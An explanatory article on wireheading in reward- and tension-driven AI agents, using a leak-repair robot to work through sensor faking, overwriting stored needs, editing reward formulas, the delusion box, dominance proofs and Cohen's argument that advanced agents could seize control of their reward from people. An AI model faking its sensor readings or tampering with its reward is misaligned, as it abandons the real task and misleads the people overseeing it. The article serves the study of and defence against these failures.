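# Wireheading in tension-reducing AI agents: when faking a sensor report replaces solving the problem

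## Tension, relief and the points at which an agent can deceive itself

Wireheading is a failure in which an artificial agent raises its reward by interfering with how that reward is measured or computed, without achieving the improvement the reward stands for. Tension-reducing agents look especially open to it. Such an agent acts on an internal number, its tension, which psychologists call drive. Tension rises when something is wrong and falls when the agent puts it right. The objection to these agents is that building one to lower a number does not guarantee that it will fix the problem behind the number. If altering the sensor also lowers the number, the agent may alter the sensor instead.

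This argument has no single author. It combines drive theory, which dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, with later work on how AI agents tamper with their rewards. The replies to it depend on what an agent evaluates when it plans, what it learns to pursue in training, and how much it can gain from a signal that it can satisfy.

### A robot and a leak

A maintenance robot looks after the pipes in a basement, where a joint begins to drip. A water sensor on the floor produces a sensor report, a reading between 0 (dry) and 1 (soaked). The robot's software copies this report into memory as a need, alongside others such as the need to recharge. Each need has a set point, such as a dry floor or a full battery. The software then computes tension, which measures how far the stored needs are from their set points. Relief is the drop in tension since a moment ago. The last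 step is the policy, the rule the robot uses to choose its next action, such as fetching a wrench or docking at the charger.

The designer wanted the leak to stop, but only the first link of this chain involves the leak itself. From the sensor onwards, the software works with numbers about the leak.

Designers usually obtain a policy by reinforcement learning. At each time step the agent observes something, acts, and receives a number called the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to collect more total reward over time. Most algorithms discount future rewards, multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37% of its value. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, divide the designer's job into two parts, building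 an agent that is good at optimising reward and building a reward process that supplies suitable rewards. The reward process typically includes the program that computes the reward and the equipment that gathers data for it. In the basement, the sensor, the memory and the tension formula therefore all belong to the reward process, and a robot with hands and access to its own software may be able to reach any of them.

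### Tension and relief as numbers

The formula comes from a theory of animal behaviour. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, a paper in the journal eLife, treat the state of an animal's body as a point in a space with one dimension for each regulated variable, such as glucose or temperature. Drive is the distance from that point to the set point. The reward of a meal is the amount by which it shortens the distance. Their general version raises each deviation to a power n, adds the results and takes the m-th root. With n = 2 and m = 1 it becomes a plain sum of squares. If h₁, h₂ and so on stand for how far each need lies from its set point:

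D(h) = h₁² + h₂² + … (one square for each need)

reward = D(h now) − D(h next)

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) uses this form for a simulated agent that fetches keys and opens doors. The agent has three needs, each ranging from 0 to 1.

Suppose the robot has two needs, water at 0.8 and charge at 0.3. Its tension is the sum of their squares, 0.64 + 0.09 = 0.73. It tightens the joint most of the way, and the floor begins to dry. The water need drops to 0.2, but the work drains the battery and raises the charge need to 0.4. Tension is now 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20, so the robot gets 0.53 in relief. Because the needs are squared, reducing a large need gives more relief than reducing a small one by the same amount. Lowering the water need from 0.8 to 0.6 gives 0.28, while lowering the charge need from 0.3 to 0.1 gives only 0.08. Keramati and Gutkin point to a similar effect in rats, which work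 harder for food the longer they have gone without it. Their model also sets n > m > 1, so that a strong need reduces the reward for satisfying a different one, as hunger inhibits sexual behaviour. The plain sum loses this feature because it sets m = 1, so a flat battery doesn't change the value of a dry floor.

The formula does not include the state of the pipe. It would also have returned 0.53 if the robot had wiped the sensor until the water need read 0.2, using the same amount of charge.

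A designer can base a robot's reward on tension in two ways. The level design penalizes the robot at every step for its current tension, so the reward is −D(h). The relief design rewards each fall in tension and penalizes each rise. Without the penalty for rises, a robot could earn reward by flooding the floor and then drying it. Suppose a prompt robot's tension over four readings is 0.73, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, and a slow robot's is 0.73, 0.73, 0.73, 0.20. Counting from the second reading, the level design gives the prompt robot a total penalty of 0.60 and the slow one 1.66. Without discounting, the relief design gives both a total reward of 0.53, because the intermediate readings cancel and only the first and last remain. With discounting at γ = 0.9, the prompt robot still receives 0.53, but the slow one receives 0.43 because its relief arrives two steps later.

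Keramati and Gutkin prove the general result: for any γ below 1, the policy that collects the most discounted relief is also the one that minimises discounted tension. The algebra is brief. For an agent that runs on without end,

total discounted relief = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

where D₀ is the tension at the start. The second bracket is the level design's total charge, so making one total as large as possible makes the other as small as possible. Two qualifications matter in practice. The rewards still look different from inside training, since a robot stuck at 0.73 all day pays 0.73 at every step under the level design and nothing at all under the relief design. And when an episode stops after T steps, as Metoyer's do, the sum gains a last term, γᵀ⁻¹D_T, in which the final tension escapes the small factor (1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 the tension on any earlier step carries one hundredth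 of its discounted weight, while the final tension carries all of it. A relief-paid robot on a short shift therefore has a good deal riding on how things read at the end. (Its total relief also cannot exceed the tension it started with.)

### Where tampering enters

The leak robot could break the chain at several places.

| Link | What should change it | What the robot could do instead | Kind of tampering |
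|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor report | The floor dries | Wrap the sensor in plastic | Input tampering |
| Stored need | The software copies in a lower report | Overwrite the memory with 0 | Input tampering |
| Tension | The needs move towards their set points | Move the set point so that a soaked floor counts as fine | Reward-function tampering |
| Relief | Tension falls | Write a large number where the learning algorithm reads its reward | Reward-function tampering |

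The choice of action depends on all four. A learning algorithm that receives false relief makes the robot more likely to repeat whatever produced it, just as it would with real relief.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of tampering. Input tampering changes the data that the reward computation reads, but not the computation itself. Their example is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. Reward-function tampering changes the computation, as when an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer writes its own update and installs a reward function that always returns the maximum. Metoyer gives his simulated agent a single action that sets every stored need to zero. He classes this as input tampering because it changes only the needs that the formula reads.

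The plastic wrapping is a difficult case because the sensor still works and correctly reports that the plastic is dry. Everitt and colleagues meet the same problem with an agent that holds a picture in front of its camera, which still shows whatever is in front of it. They therefore define input tampering as pushing the relation between the reading and the features of the world that matter for the task outside the range the designer intended. An agent that turns its head also changes what its camera shows, but this is acceptable. It is probably also acceptable for a robot to move its sensor to another corner to look for the source of a drip. Tampering therefore depends partly on the designer's intentions, and an engineer could not identify every case of it from a wiring diagram.

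Some tricks leave the whole chain accurate. If the robot shuts off the building's main valve, the floor dries, the sensor correctly reports a dry floor and tension falls, but the tenants have no water. This is reward hacking, which means getting a good score on the stated objective in a way the designer did not intend. Wireheading is the kind of reward hacking in which the measurement or the computation becomes false, as when the robot puts a bag over its sensor. Farming is another kind. If the designer adds a fixed bonus for every finished repair, the robot can repeatedly loosen a sound joint, tighten it again and collect the bonus, all while the sensor works correctly. Metoyer describes an agent that drops a key and picks it up again because each pick-up relieves a need.

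Everitt and colleagues note that some authors use the word wireheading only for interference with the reward program and its output. The wider sense is more useful for a tension-reducing agent, since faking a report and editing the formula lower the same number. Wireheading is still worth distinguishing from farming and the valve trick because the remedies differ. A designer can rewrite the objective so that closed valves and repeated repairs earn nothing, but any objective about the floor, however well written, depends on some reading of the floor.

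### Drives, rats and the word

In his drive-reduction theory of 1943, the American psychologist Clark Hull proposed that a bodily need produces a drive and that an animal learns to repeat the actions that have reduced that drive. Keramati and Gutkin, who were inspired by Hull, list the criticisms of his theory. One criticism, which bears directly on the robot, is that food entering an animal through a vein reduces its need but does not reward it.

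Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain cannot wait for digestion, so it estimates from taste and smell how much a mouthful will reduce the need. It computes the reward from that estimate, while the body changes by the true amount. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals could get water by pecking a key. Animals that received the water by mouth learned to peck the key, but those that received the same amount through a tube into the stomach never did. Saccharin produces the opposite error, since it tastes sweet but has no calories, and animals seek it anyway. On this account, animals already learn from a sensor report rather than from the need itself. Keramati and Gutkin add that their proof, which ties reward-seeking to a stable body, holds only as long as the estimate is unbiased. A robot that bags its water sensor deliberately biases the estimate, so it no longer meets that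 condition.

The best-known example of wireheading comes from a laboratory accident. Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, describes how James Olds, a psychologist new to brain surgery, aimed an electrode at a rat's midbrain but placed it far forward in the forebrain. The rat kept returning to the spot on the table where Olds had switched on the current, and when he chose a different spot, the rat came to prefer that one. Olds and Peter Milner then studied the effect in an experiment in which rats pressed a bar to stimulate their own brains, and published the results in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954).

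In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) reports how often rats pressed a pedal that could stimulate their brains. The pedal sat where a rat would step on it while looking out of the box's only opening. With no current, rats pressed it about 25 times in the first hour and at most five times an hour after that. With a rewarding current, they pressed it at least 200 times an hour from the start, and up to 7,000 times an hour at the most effective electrode sites. Everitt and colleagues cite the rats as a real case of reward-function tampering and describe them as forgetting to eat and sleep, but Olds's results are more mixed. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, then slept before starting again. Another, with its electrode in the forebrain, pressed 1,000 times a day whether it had the pedal for one hour or all 24, so even direct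 stimulation seems to have sated some animals.

Olds took the results as evidence against drive reduction, at least in part, rather than presenting the rats as drive reducers that had found a short cut. The theory held that reward is a fall in stimulation, but here strong stimulation was itself rewarding. At some sites the same current also made rats eat more. The closest counterpart in the basement example is therefore the robot in the last row of the table, which writes to its own reward. The match with a faked water report is looser than the usual retelling suggests. Larry Niven coined the word "wireheading" later, in his 1969 novella *Death by Ecstasy*, part of a series of stories in which a wirehead sends current into the pleasure centre of his own brain. Writers on AI borrowed it for agents that tamper with their own reward.

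The rat experiments showed that direct stimulation can reinforce behaviour, but they do not by themselves show what an artificial agent will do. Olds and Milner implanted the electrode, connected it to a lever and put the rat beside the lever. Nobody sets up such a shortcut for the leak robot. It would have to discover the effect of covering its sensor by accident, or predict it, and would then need some reason to prefer the plastic bag to the wrench.

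## Why faking the sensor report can be the best plan

A robot that plans ahead has a reason to prefer the bag whenever it predicts lower tension with the bag than with the wrench. Its software can be in perfect order. The argument rests on four premises:

1. The agent ranks its plans by the tension it expects from each, and carries out the plan with the lowest total.
2. The tension in that ranking is the number the agent will later compute from its reports, whether or not the reports are true.
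3. Some action open to the agent changes the reports and leaves the world as it was.
4. That action is cheaper, surer or faster than the repair, by enough to give it the lower total.

An agent that meets all four conditions fakes the report. Tomasik (2014) generally expects wireheading to be uncommon, but describes how such an agent would reason. If its goal is to maximise reported reward, the "fastest and surest way" is to rewrite its own code to report the maximum. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives a similar example of a board-game agent that tampers with the sensor that counts the score. It adds that an agent with an easy source of high reward won't be inclined to give it up.

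The three main answers to the objection are each directed at a different premise. The second premise doesn't apply to an agent that uses its present formula to score plans by the modelled state of the floor, because the agent predicts that the bag will leave the floor wet and counts that against the bag. Other writers doubt the first premise, because training on relief might produce a robot that is simply disposed to fix leaks and doesn't rank plans by tension. The third answer, from bounded signals, is that the fourth premise fails because a dry floor already brings the water term to zero and no fake can bring it lower.

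The remaining premise, the third, is a matter of engineering. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) want architectures in which agents do not control their reward signals and cannot gain control of them. Putting the water sensor in a locked housing would be a first step, but a maintenance robot carries tools that could open it.

### What the bag and the wrench cost

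Suppose the robot works a ten-hour shift and receives a penalty of 1 for every hour in which its water report reads wet. This is the level design from earlier, with tension simplified to 1 or 0. If the robot ignores the leak, its total penalty is 10.

Repairing the joint takes 3 hours and 2 units of effort. The robot's penalty is 3 for the hours the sensor reads wet during the repair, plus 2 for the effort. The repair fails 10% of the time, and the sensor then reads wet for the remaining 7 hours, which adds 0.7 on average. The expected penalty is 3 + 2 + 0.7 = 5.7. Bagging the sensor takes a moment, always works and has a penalty of 0.5 for effort, so it is a much better plan for the robot.

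Most of that margin comes from time and effort, and only a little from the risk of failure, so even a perfectly reliable repair would cost 5. But the ranking depends on these values. If fixing the joint took only a quarter of an hour and 0.1 units of effort, and worked 99 times in 100, using the wrench would cost about 0.45, less than using the bag.

Adding a flood to the example reverses the robot's choice. If the joint is still leaking at the end of the shift, water reaches the robot's charging dock and does damage worth 10, which registers through readings the robot cannot alter. The repair fails one time in ten, so its expected total rises to 5.7 + 1 = 6.7, while the total for bagging the sensor rises to 0.5 + 10 = 10.5. Repair now has the lower total, as it would for any damage above about 5.8.

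| Plan | Total without flood damage | Total with flood damage of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the leak | 10 | 20 |
| Repair the joint | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Bag the sensor | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| Bag the sensor, then repair the joint | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The reversal depends on two things besides the size of the damage. The robot must plan far enough ahead to foresee the flood, since a robot that looks only one hour ahead would still use the bag. The damage must also show up in a reading that the robot can't fake. If it could also bag the sensor on the dock, the flood would stop affecting the ranking, just as the wet floor did.

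In the last row of the table, however, the robot bags the sensor and then mends the pipe. It avoids the three hours of wet readings, so its total of 3.5 beats the 6.7 for honest repair. The drawback is that a bagged sensor cannot show whether the joint still drips. An honest robot could notice a failed repair and try once more, but that only lowers its total to about 5.6. So the threat of a flood makes this robot fix the pipe but doesn't stop it from tampering with the sensor. Whether an agent will tamper is a separate question from whether it will abandon its task, and an argument may settle only one of them.

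### The delusion box

The bag hides one reading, but Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, considered a shortcut that could falsify everything an agent observes. They split the world into an inner environment and a "delusion box", which every observation passes through on its way to the agent. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program that the box uses to convert the true observation into the one the agent receives. The program leaves observations unaltered until the agent changes it.

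The agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment consistent with its experience. No computer could run AIXI, but it shows what a planner with unlimited intelligence would do. The four variants choose actions by the same procedure but differ in what they value and how they weigh the future.

The reinforcement-learning agent values reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, and reward is part of what it observes. It programs the box to output 1. Ring and Orseau calculate how confident it must be that the box exists. Call that probability P, and let r be the average reward it could earn honestly. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), and this is generous to honesty, since it assumes a perfect reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

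P > 1 / (2 − r)

If honest work earns 0.5, the agent needs to be two-thirds sure. If it earns 0.9, the agent needs to be about 91% sure. At 1, the threshold is 100%, and the argument no longer shows that the agent must use the box.

The goal-seeking agent resembles the leak robot more closely. Its goal is a pattern of observations, such as a run of dry readings, and it can achieve the goal only once, so an unlimited supply of fake reward is no use to it. It uses the box only because the box is faster, and the value of achieving the goal halves with every step of delay. If the box can display the required readings in 3 steps and real work would take 10, the agent prefers the box when it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 128.

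A third agent values correct predictions. It sets the box to produce a sequence it can predict perfectly, replacing real observations that it might have predicted wrongly. The fourth, a knowledge-seeking agent, values ruling out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible. It can learn nothing about the inner environment from a program it wrote itself, so it has reason to look at the real observations. Ring and Orseau argue that the fully informed version of this agent will not consistently use the box, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

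They call these results "statements" backed by "arguments", and give rigorous proofs only where they can. They also assume that the agent has already explored enough to be as confident of the box as the argument requires. The leak robot might never get that far. (When the environment can also rewrite an agent's code, their reward maximiser behaves like an agent whose only task is to survive.)

Ring and Orseau also point out that the reinforcement learner replaces its reward and can leave its other observations intact, while the goal-seeker and the predictor must replace the observations themselves and so can no longer see the world. A robot with a bag over its water sensor has the same problem as the goal-seeker and the predictor. If it overwrote its stored water need instead, it could still read the sensor and would know how close the water was to its charging dock. A robot that could do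 either might well choose to overwrite the stored need, and an engineer who checked only the sensor would miss the change.

### An inner reward that the agent never sees

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the delusion box to a single function. In their model, a judge looks at the true state of the world and issues an inner reward. The agent receives only an observed reward:

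observed reward = d(inner reward)

The self-delusion function d is part of the state of the world, so the agent's actions can change it. Without tampering, d returns its input unchanged. The main example is a chess agent that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the agent alters its sensor so that it always reports a win, d returns 1 regardless of the game's result.

For simplicity the agent takes one action and receives one reward. A reinforcement-learning agent gives each action the value

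value = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × observed reward)

The inner reward does not appear in this formula. Everitt and Hutter compare the reinforcement learner with a utility agent, which values the outcome itself instead of the observed reward. Suppose a wet floor has an inner reward of −1 and a dry floor 0, and that time and effort don't matter. The wrench works 90% of the time, so both agents value it at −0.1. The bag leaves the floor wet but always makes the sensor report a dry one. The reinforcement learner values the bag at 0 and chooses it only because it is more reliable than the wrench. The utility agent values the bag at −1 and chooses the wrench.

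Everitt and Hutter also tried this in a toy program. It had 20 states, made by combining five inner states with four versions of d, which left the reward alone, reversed its sign, always returned −3 or always returned 3. The reinforcement-learning agent always went to a state where d always returned 3. Since that delusion returns 3 in all five inner states, the agent ranked those states equally. Similarly, a robot with a perfect fake has no preference between a flooded basement and a dry one.

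An agent can still prefer to fake its sensor report when it treats reward as evidence about its goal rather than as the goal itself. Everitt and Hutter show this with a chess agent that considers two theories of what its judge wants. Losing is worth −1 under the first theory, which has probability 2/3, and 1 under the second. A neutral position is worth 0 under both. The agent can lose on purpose and set its sensor to report 1. Only the second theory fits a reward of 1 after a loss, so the agent predicts that it will become certain of that theory, under which the loss is worth 1. It therefore prefers losing to a neutral position. Everitt and Hutter prove that without some further restriction on its actions, this kind of agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser does.

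### The message and what it stands for

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, extend the worry about evidence to agents in general that learn their goals from what they observe. A reward is a message that the designer approves of something in the world. Cohen and colleagues argue that the agent can never tell the message apart from the thing the designer meant to approve of. It may conclude that the designer wanted the reward itself to be sent, and no observation can refute this.

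Cohen and Hutter explained the idea in a popular article that The Decoder republished. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera shows the number to an agent, which gets it as reward. Every past reward has matched both the number on the box and the number the camera recorded. A sufficiently advanced agent would consider both explanations of its reward and look for an easy test, such as holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, so the agent drops the theory that reward matches the box and starts controlling what the camera records.

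The leak robot could run the same test with its bag. Until now, its tension has fallen when the floor dried and the sensor read dry at the same time. If it bags the sensor while there is still a puddle underneath, its tension falls anyway, which is evidence against the theory that only a dry floor brings relief. The argument is strong because the robot could never get comparable evidence against the theory that a dry report brings relief, since all its relief comes through reports.

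The full argument is about very advanced agents, and it needs six assumptions. Cohen restates them in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, where he also says how far he trusts each one:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a human does.
2. When it plans under uncertainty, it understands the costs and benefits of learning more and acts rationally on them.
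3. It has no large built-in bias against the theory that its goal concerns the physical delivery of the reward.
4. An experiment that separates the two theories is possible, and both theories predict that it will cost little.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out some achievement, an agent with a rich enough range of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in a game, if winning is possible.

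The first four explain why an agent would come to care about the message. The last two, which aren't needed for the concern about one robot and one bag, support the much larger conclusion that such an agent could take control of its reward away from people, with fatal results for them.

Cohen is least sure of the second, third and fourth assumptions. He deliberately tilts his estimates towards optimism, giving a 40% chance that at least 40% of very advanced agents would violate the second, even if their builders made no effort to avoid the problem. He gives a 25% chance that at least 35% would violate the third, and a 30% chance that at least 30% would violate the fourth. For each of the other three, he puts the chance at 15% or less.

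Cohen's example against the third assumption is an agent that has only seen chess boards. "The world is a chess board" is a much shorter theory than one that includes a planet, a computer and a memory cell that records wins, so the agent may never seriously consider the longer theory. Cohen expects this protection to disappear once agents do useful work in the physical world. The leak robot falls between these cases. If it was trained in simulated basements where nothing could cover a sensor, it may have no theory in which the sensor is an object, but it would probably form one after a week of replacing real sensors.

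The fourth assumption depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Testing whether the bag works takes 0.5 in effort, which is small compared with the up to 10 at stake over a ten-hour shift. A robot that cares only about the next hour has at most 1 at stake, so the test would take at least half as much effort as it could gain. Cohen therefore names short planning horizons as a direct way to cast doubt on the assumption.

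Cohen's agent has to guess its goal from a stream of rewards, whereas a tension-reducing agent's designer may have given it the tension formula. Cohen dismisses this difference in his essay because, if the formula takes observations as input, the agent can still interfere with the observations. He is right if the agent applies the formula to whatever its sensors will report, but this is less clear if the agent applies it to its own model of the pipe. He doubts that designers could supply a good enough model.

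### A proof that faking dominates

The arguments so far depend on what an agent believes or prefers in particular cases. Africa and Ting prove a general result, which they call wireheading dominance. In their setting the agent's reward depends only on what it observes. Task actions can change observations only by changing the world, and a wireheading action changes them directly. They assume the following:

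- Every reward lies between 0 and 1.
- The wireheading action always brings an expected reward of 1.
- No task action, in any state, brings an expected reward above a fixed number c, and c is less than 1.
- The wireheading action is available in every state.

The paper's lemma, proved in five steps, says that the wireheading action has a strictly higher value than any task action, in every state and for any discount factor 0 ≤ γ < 1.

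**Step 1.** An agent that wireheads at every step receives 1 each time. Its discounted total is

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

**Step 2.** The largest possible reward is 1, so 1 / (1 − γ) is the best achievable total from every state.

**Step 3.** Wireheading now and acting in the best possible way afterwards is therefore worth

1 + γ / (1 − γ) = 1 / (1 − γ)

**Step 4.** A task action now brings at most c. Whatever state it leads to, the best achievable total from there is again 1 / (1 − γ), and one step of delay multiplies this by γ. The task action is therefore worth at most

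c + γ / (1 − γ)

**Step 5.** Subtract the result of step 4 from the result of step 3. The terms with γ cancel, and the difference is at least

1 − c

This is greater than 0 because c is less than 1, which completes the proof.

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and c = 0.8, wireheading from the start is worth 10. One honest step followed by wireheading is worth at most 9.8, and never wireheading is worth at most 8. Taking one honest step before wireheading loses at least 0.2 at every discount factor, so making the agent more patient does not help. Better task actions do not help either if they all stay at or below c.

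Africa and Ting apply the lemma to a language model whose reward is the grade it gives its own answer, then test the prediction on small models. If the model's answers are imperfect, it earns less than 1 on average by grading itself honestly, but it can give itself 1 even for nonsense.

### When honest work also earns the maximum

The proof needs c to be strictly less than 1, because with c = 1 its last line gives a difference of at least 0, which allows a tie. The assumption is reasonable for a self-graded summary, since hardly any summary is perfect, but it can fail for a leak. Suppose a wet report gives a reward of 0 and a dry report gives 1. Once the robot has mended the joint, it gets 1 at every step by doing nothing, with the sensor working normally. If the floor stays dry, the bag cannot increase that reward.

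The bag still has an advantage while the floor is wet, and the size of this advantage is easy to calculate. Suppose the repair takes k steps and always works. Bagging the sensor at once is worth 1 / (1 − γ). Repairing the joint is worth γᵏ / (1 − γ), because the robot earns nothing for k steps and 1 from then on. The difference is

1 + γ + … + γᵏ⁻¹

which is never more than k. For a repair of three steps, faking gains 2.71 out of 10 when γ is 0.9. When γ is 0.99 it gains 2.97 out of 100, or about 3%. A robot that plans over a long future has little to gain from saving three steps, although a strict maximiser would still take it.

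If the repair fails one time in ten and the robot gets no second attempt, the expected loss is a tenth of the reward it would have earned from a dry floor. At γ = 0.99 this comes to 9.7, more than three times the loss from the delay, so a patient robot stands to lose more from a repair that might not hold than from a slow one. If it can check the joint and try again, most of this loss is replaced by further delay. Effort counts separately, in favour of whichever plan requires less.

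When a repair would also bring tension to zero, faking the report can be the better plan only if it takes less effort, is faster or is more reliable. A designer can change all three factors, for example by providing a better wrench or making the sensor harder to reach. If the two plans rank exactly equal, the agent needs another way to choose, and Ring and Orseau's agents break ties by something like alphabetical order.

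Other demonstrations of wireheading give the fake a higher reward from the start. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealised learning agents, puts a special tile on a grid. An agent that visits the tile can replace all its later rewards with the largest number the software allows, about 10¹⁶, which is far more than it can get anywhere else on the grid. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) contains a second dominance proof, with an action called REWIRE that fixes every future reward at a set level. The proof assumes that even half of that level exceeds any legitimate reward. Both results are correct for agents with those rewards, but a tension-reducing agent with an honest way to reach zero tension does not have such rewards.

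Metoyer makes a similar observation about research on reward tampering. In most of it, exploiting the reward channel is the best policy for the reward the agent is optimising, and the open question is whether the agent will find the exploit. In his own setting, a perfect planner with the same reward as the trained agent would keep working on the task. If the trained agent instead gives up the task for the action that sets its needs to zero, the cause must be how it learned.

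## Agents that judge plans by the world they model

One answer to the objection is to have the robot's planner score the predicted state of the pipe and the floor instead of the tension the robot will later compute. The planner scores that state by the standard the robot holds now.

Yudkowsky (2001) gave an early version of this answer in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He was replying to the claim that any indicator of success must become a system's real goal, so that a mind with a counter of goals achieved would end up wanting only a high count. He argued that if this confusion were inevitable, the mind would go on to want the belief that the count is high, and then whatever indicates that belief. His main point is that an AI judges possible futures by its current goals. If it pictures itself full of pleasure because its goal system has broken down, its reaction is "Uh oh" rather than "Oh boy!"

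Yudkowsky also discusses a real case, Eurisko, a program that invented rules of thumb and rated their worth. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat described it in 1983. One rule reached nearly the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers for every valuable conjecture. Lenat's remedy was a small block of code that the rules could not modify. Yudkowsky thought this would work for a simple program but not, in the long run, for a capable one, which would have to judge such tampering bad by its own goals.

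Yudkowsky argues that an AI can guard its own goal system without circular reasoning, because a goal is distinct from the way memory stores it. It would be circular for a man to care about hamburgers because he would otherwise own fewer of them. But someone who values their intelligence can refuse a lobotomy without circularity, even though their frontal lobes take part in the decision. The leak robot's set point is a number in memory that helps keep the floor dry, so the robot can protect the number for the sake of the floor.

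In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) predicts more generally that almost all systems that approach economic rationality will protect their utility functions (the formulas that score outcomes) and guard against corruption of whatever measures their utility. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that resists an attempt to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. The argument is more convincing for the formula than for the sensor. If the robot's utility function counted the wins shown on a display, the robot would have just as much reason to protect the function, but no reason to keep the display accurate.

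### Two planners and one bag

Take two robots with the same tools, the same sensors and the same model of the basement. The report planner scores the sensor reports it expects, and the floor planner scores the floor it expects. As before, the shift lasts ten hours and each wet hour costs 1. Both robots evaluate the plan "cover the sensor":

1. The model predicts the floor. The joint goes on dripping, so the floor is wet for all ten hours.
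2. The model predicts the readings. The sensor is inside a dry bag, so it reports dry for all ten hours.
3. The planner passes one of these predictions to the tension formula. The report planner passes the readings and gets 0. The floor planner passes the state of the floor and gets 10.
4. Both add 0.5 for the effort of fitting the bag, which makes 0.5 for the report planner and 10.5 for the floor planner.
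5. Both compare the result with 5.7, the expected cost of the repair. The report planner takes the bag and the floor planner takes the wrench.

The two robots agree on every fact, including that the bagged sensor will be wrong. They differ only in which prediction they use in the formula at step 3.

| Plan | Report planner's total | Floor planner's total |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the leak | 10 | 10 |
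| Repair the joint | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Bag the sensor | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| Bag the sensor, then repair the joint | 2.5 | 6.2 |

The report planner bagged the sensor despite the threat of a flood. The floor planner has no reason to bag it, since bagging takes effort and doesn't shorten the three hours that the floor is wet during the repair. It also benefits from leaving the sensor uncovered, because the chance to retry a failed repair lowers its expected total from 5.7 to about 5.5.

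Step 3 does not settle what happens if the robot can move its set point so that a soaked floor counts as fine. The edited formula would score the wet floor at 0 and the present formula scores it at 10, so the outcome depends on which formula the planner uses. Combining the two choices gives four designs:

| | Uses the formula it will have later | Uses the formula it has now |
|---|---|---|
| Scores predicted reports | Gains from the bag and from moving the set point | Gains from the bag |
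| Scores the predicted floor | Gains from moving the set point | Gains from neither |

Yudkowsky's "Uh oh" belongs to the right-hand column. On its own, it doesn't get a robot to the bottom row.

### Utility computed on a learned model

The bottom row is the subject of Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*. Hibbard wanted an agent that would leave Ring and Orseau's delusion box alone, even though nobody had programmed its model of the world in advance. His agent works in two stages. It infers a model of its environment from everything it has observed and done, and then computes utility from the state of that model:

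utility = sum over possible states of the world of (probability of the state, given the history × utility of the state)

Hibbard compares this with his concern for his dogs. He cannot see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges their welfare by that belief.

The history has to include the agent's actions as well as its observations. Suppose the leak robot is 90% sure that the floor is wet, and its sensor is wrong one time in a hundred. If an uncovered sensor reads dry, the probability of a wet floor falls to about 8%. If the robot has just bagged the sensor, it expects a dry reading whether or not the floor is wet, so the probability stays at 90%.

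Hibbard gives an example in which delusion lowers an agent's score. Three on-off variables run through a repeating cycle, with a 1% chance at each step that one of them takes the wrong value. The agent can observe two of the variables and scores a point whenever it correctly guesses the third. It also has a switch that replaces both observations with values it chooses. If the agent uses the switch, it loses track of the cycle, and its guesses gradually become no better than chance, earning an average of half a point each. The agent's model predicts this loss, so the agent doesn't use the switch.

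Hibbard admits that he argues from examples and has no proof for a broad class of agents. The motive to keep watching also depends on the 1% unpredictability. In a perfectly predictable world, an agent that had learned the cycle could always guess correctly without looking, so it would gain nothing from clear sensors. Basements are not perfectly predictable, and even in a world that was, the agent would gain nothing from the switch either.

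### Finding the incentive in a diagram

Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna, in the paper on reward tampering discussed earlier, looked for a method that would not depend on working through one example at a time. Everitt and colleagues draw an agent's situation as a causal influence diagram, with squares for its decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. For a robot that maximises the reward it will observe, the main paths are:

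action → floor → report → reward

action → bag → report → reward

action → formula → reward

An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path from one of its decisions to a reward. Here the floor, the bag and the formula all lie on such paths, although the designer wanted only the path through the floor. If something can affect a reward only through the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative, as when it wipes a dirty lens. The method can rule out an incentive but can't confirm one, because an arrow marks only a possible effect.

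Planning with the current reward function removes the third path, because the agent scores every future state with the formula it has now, which no future action can change. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite any part of their own code.

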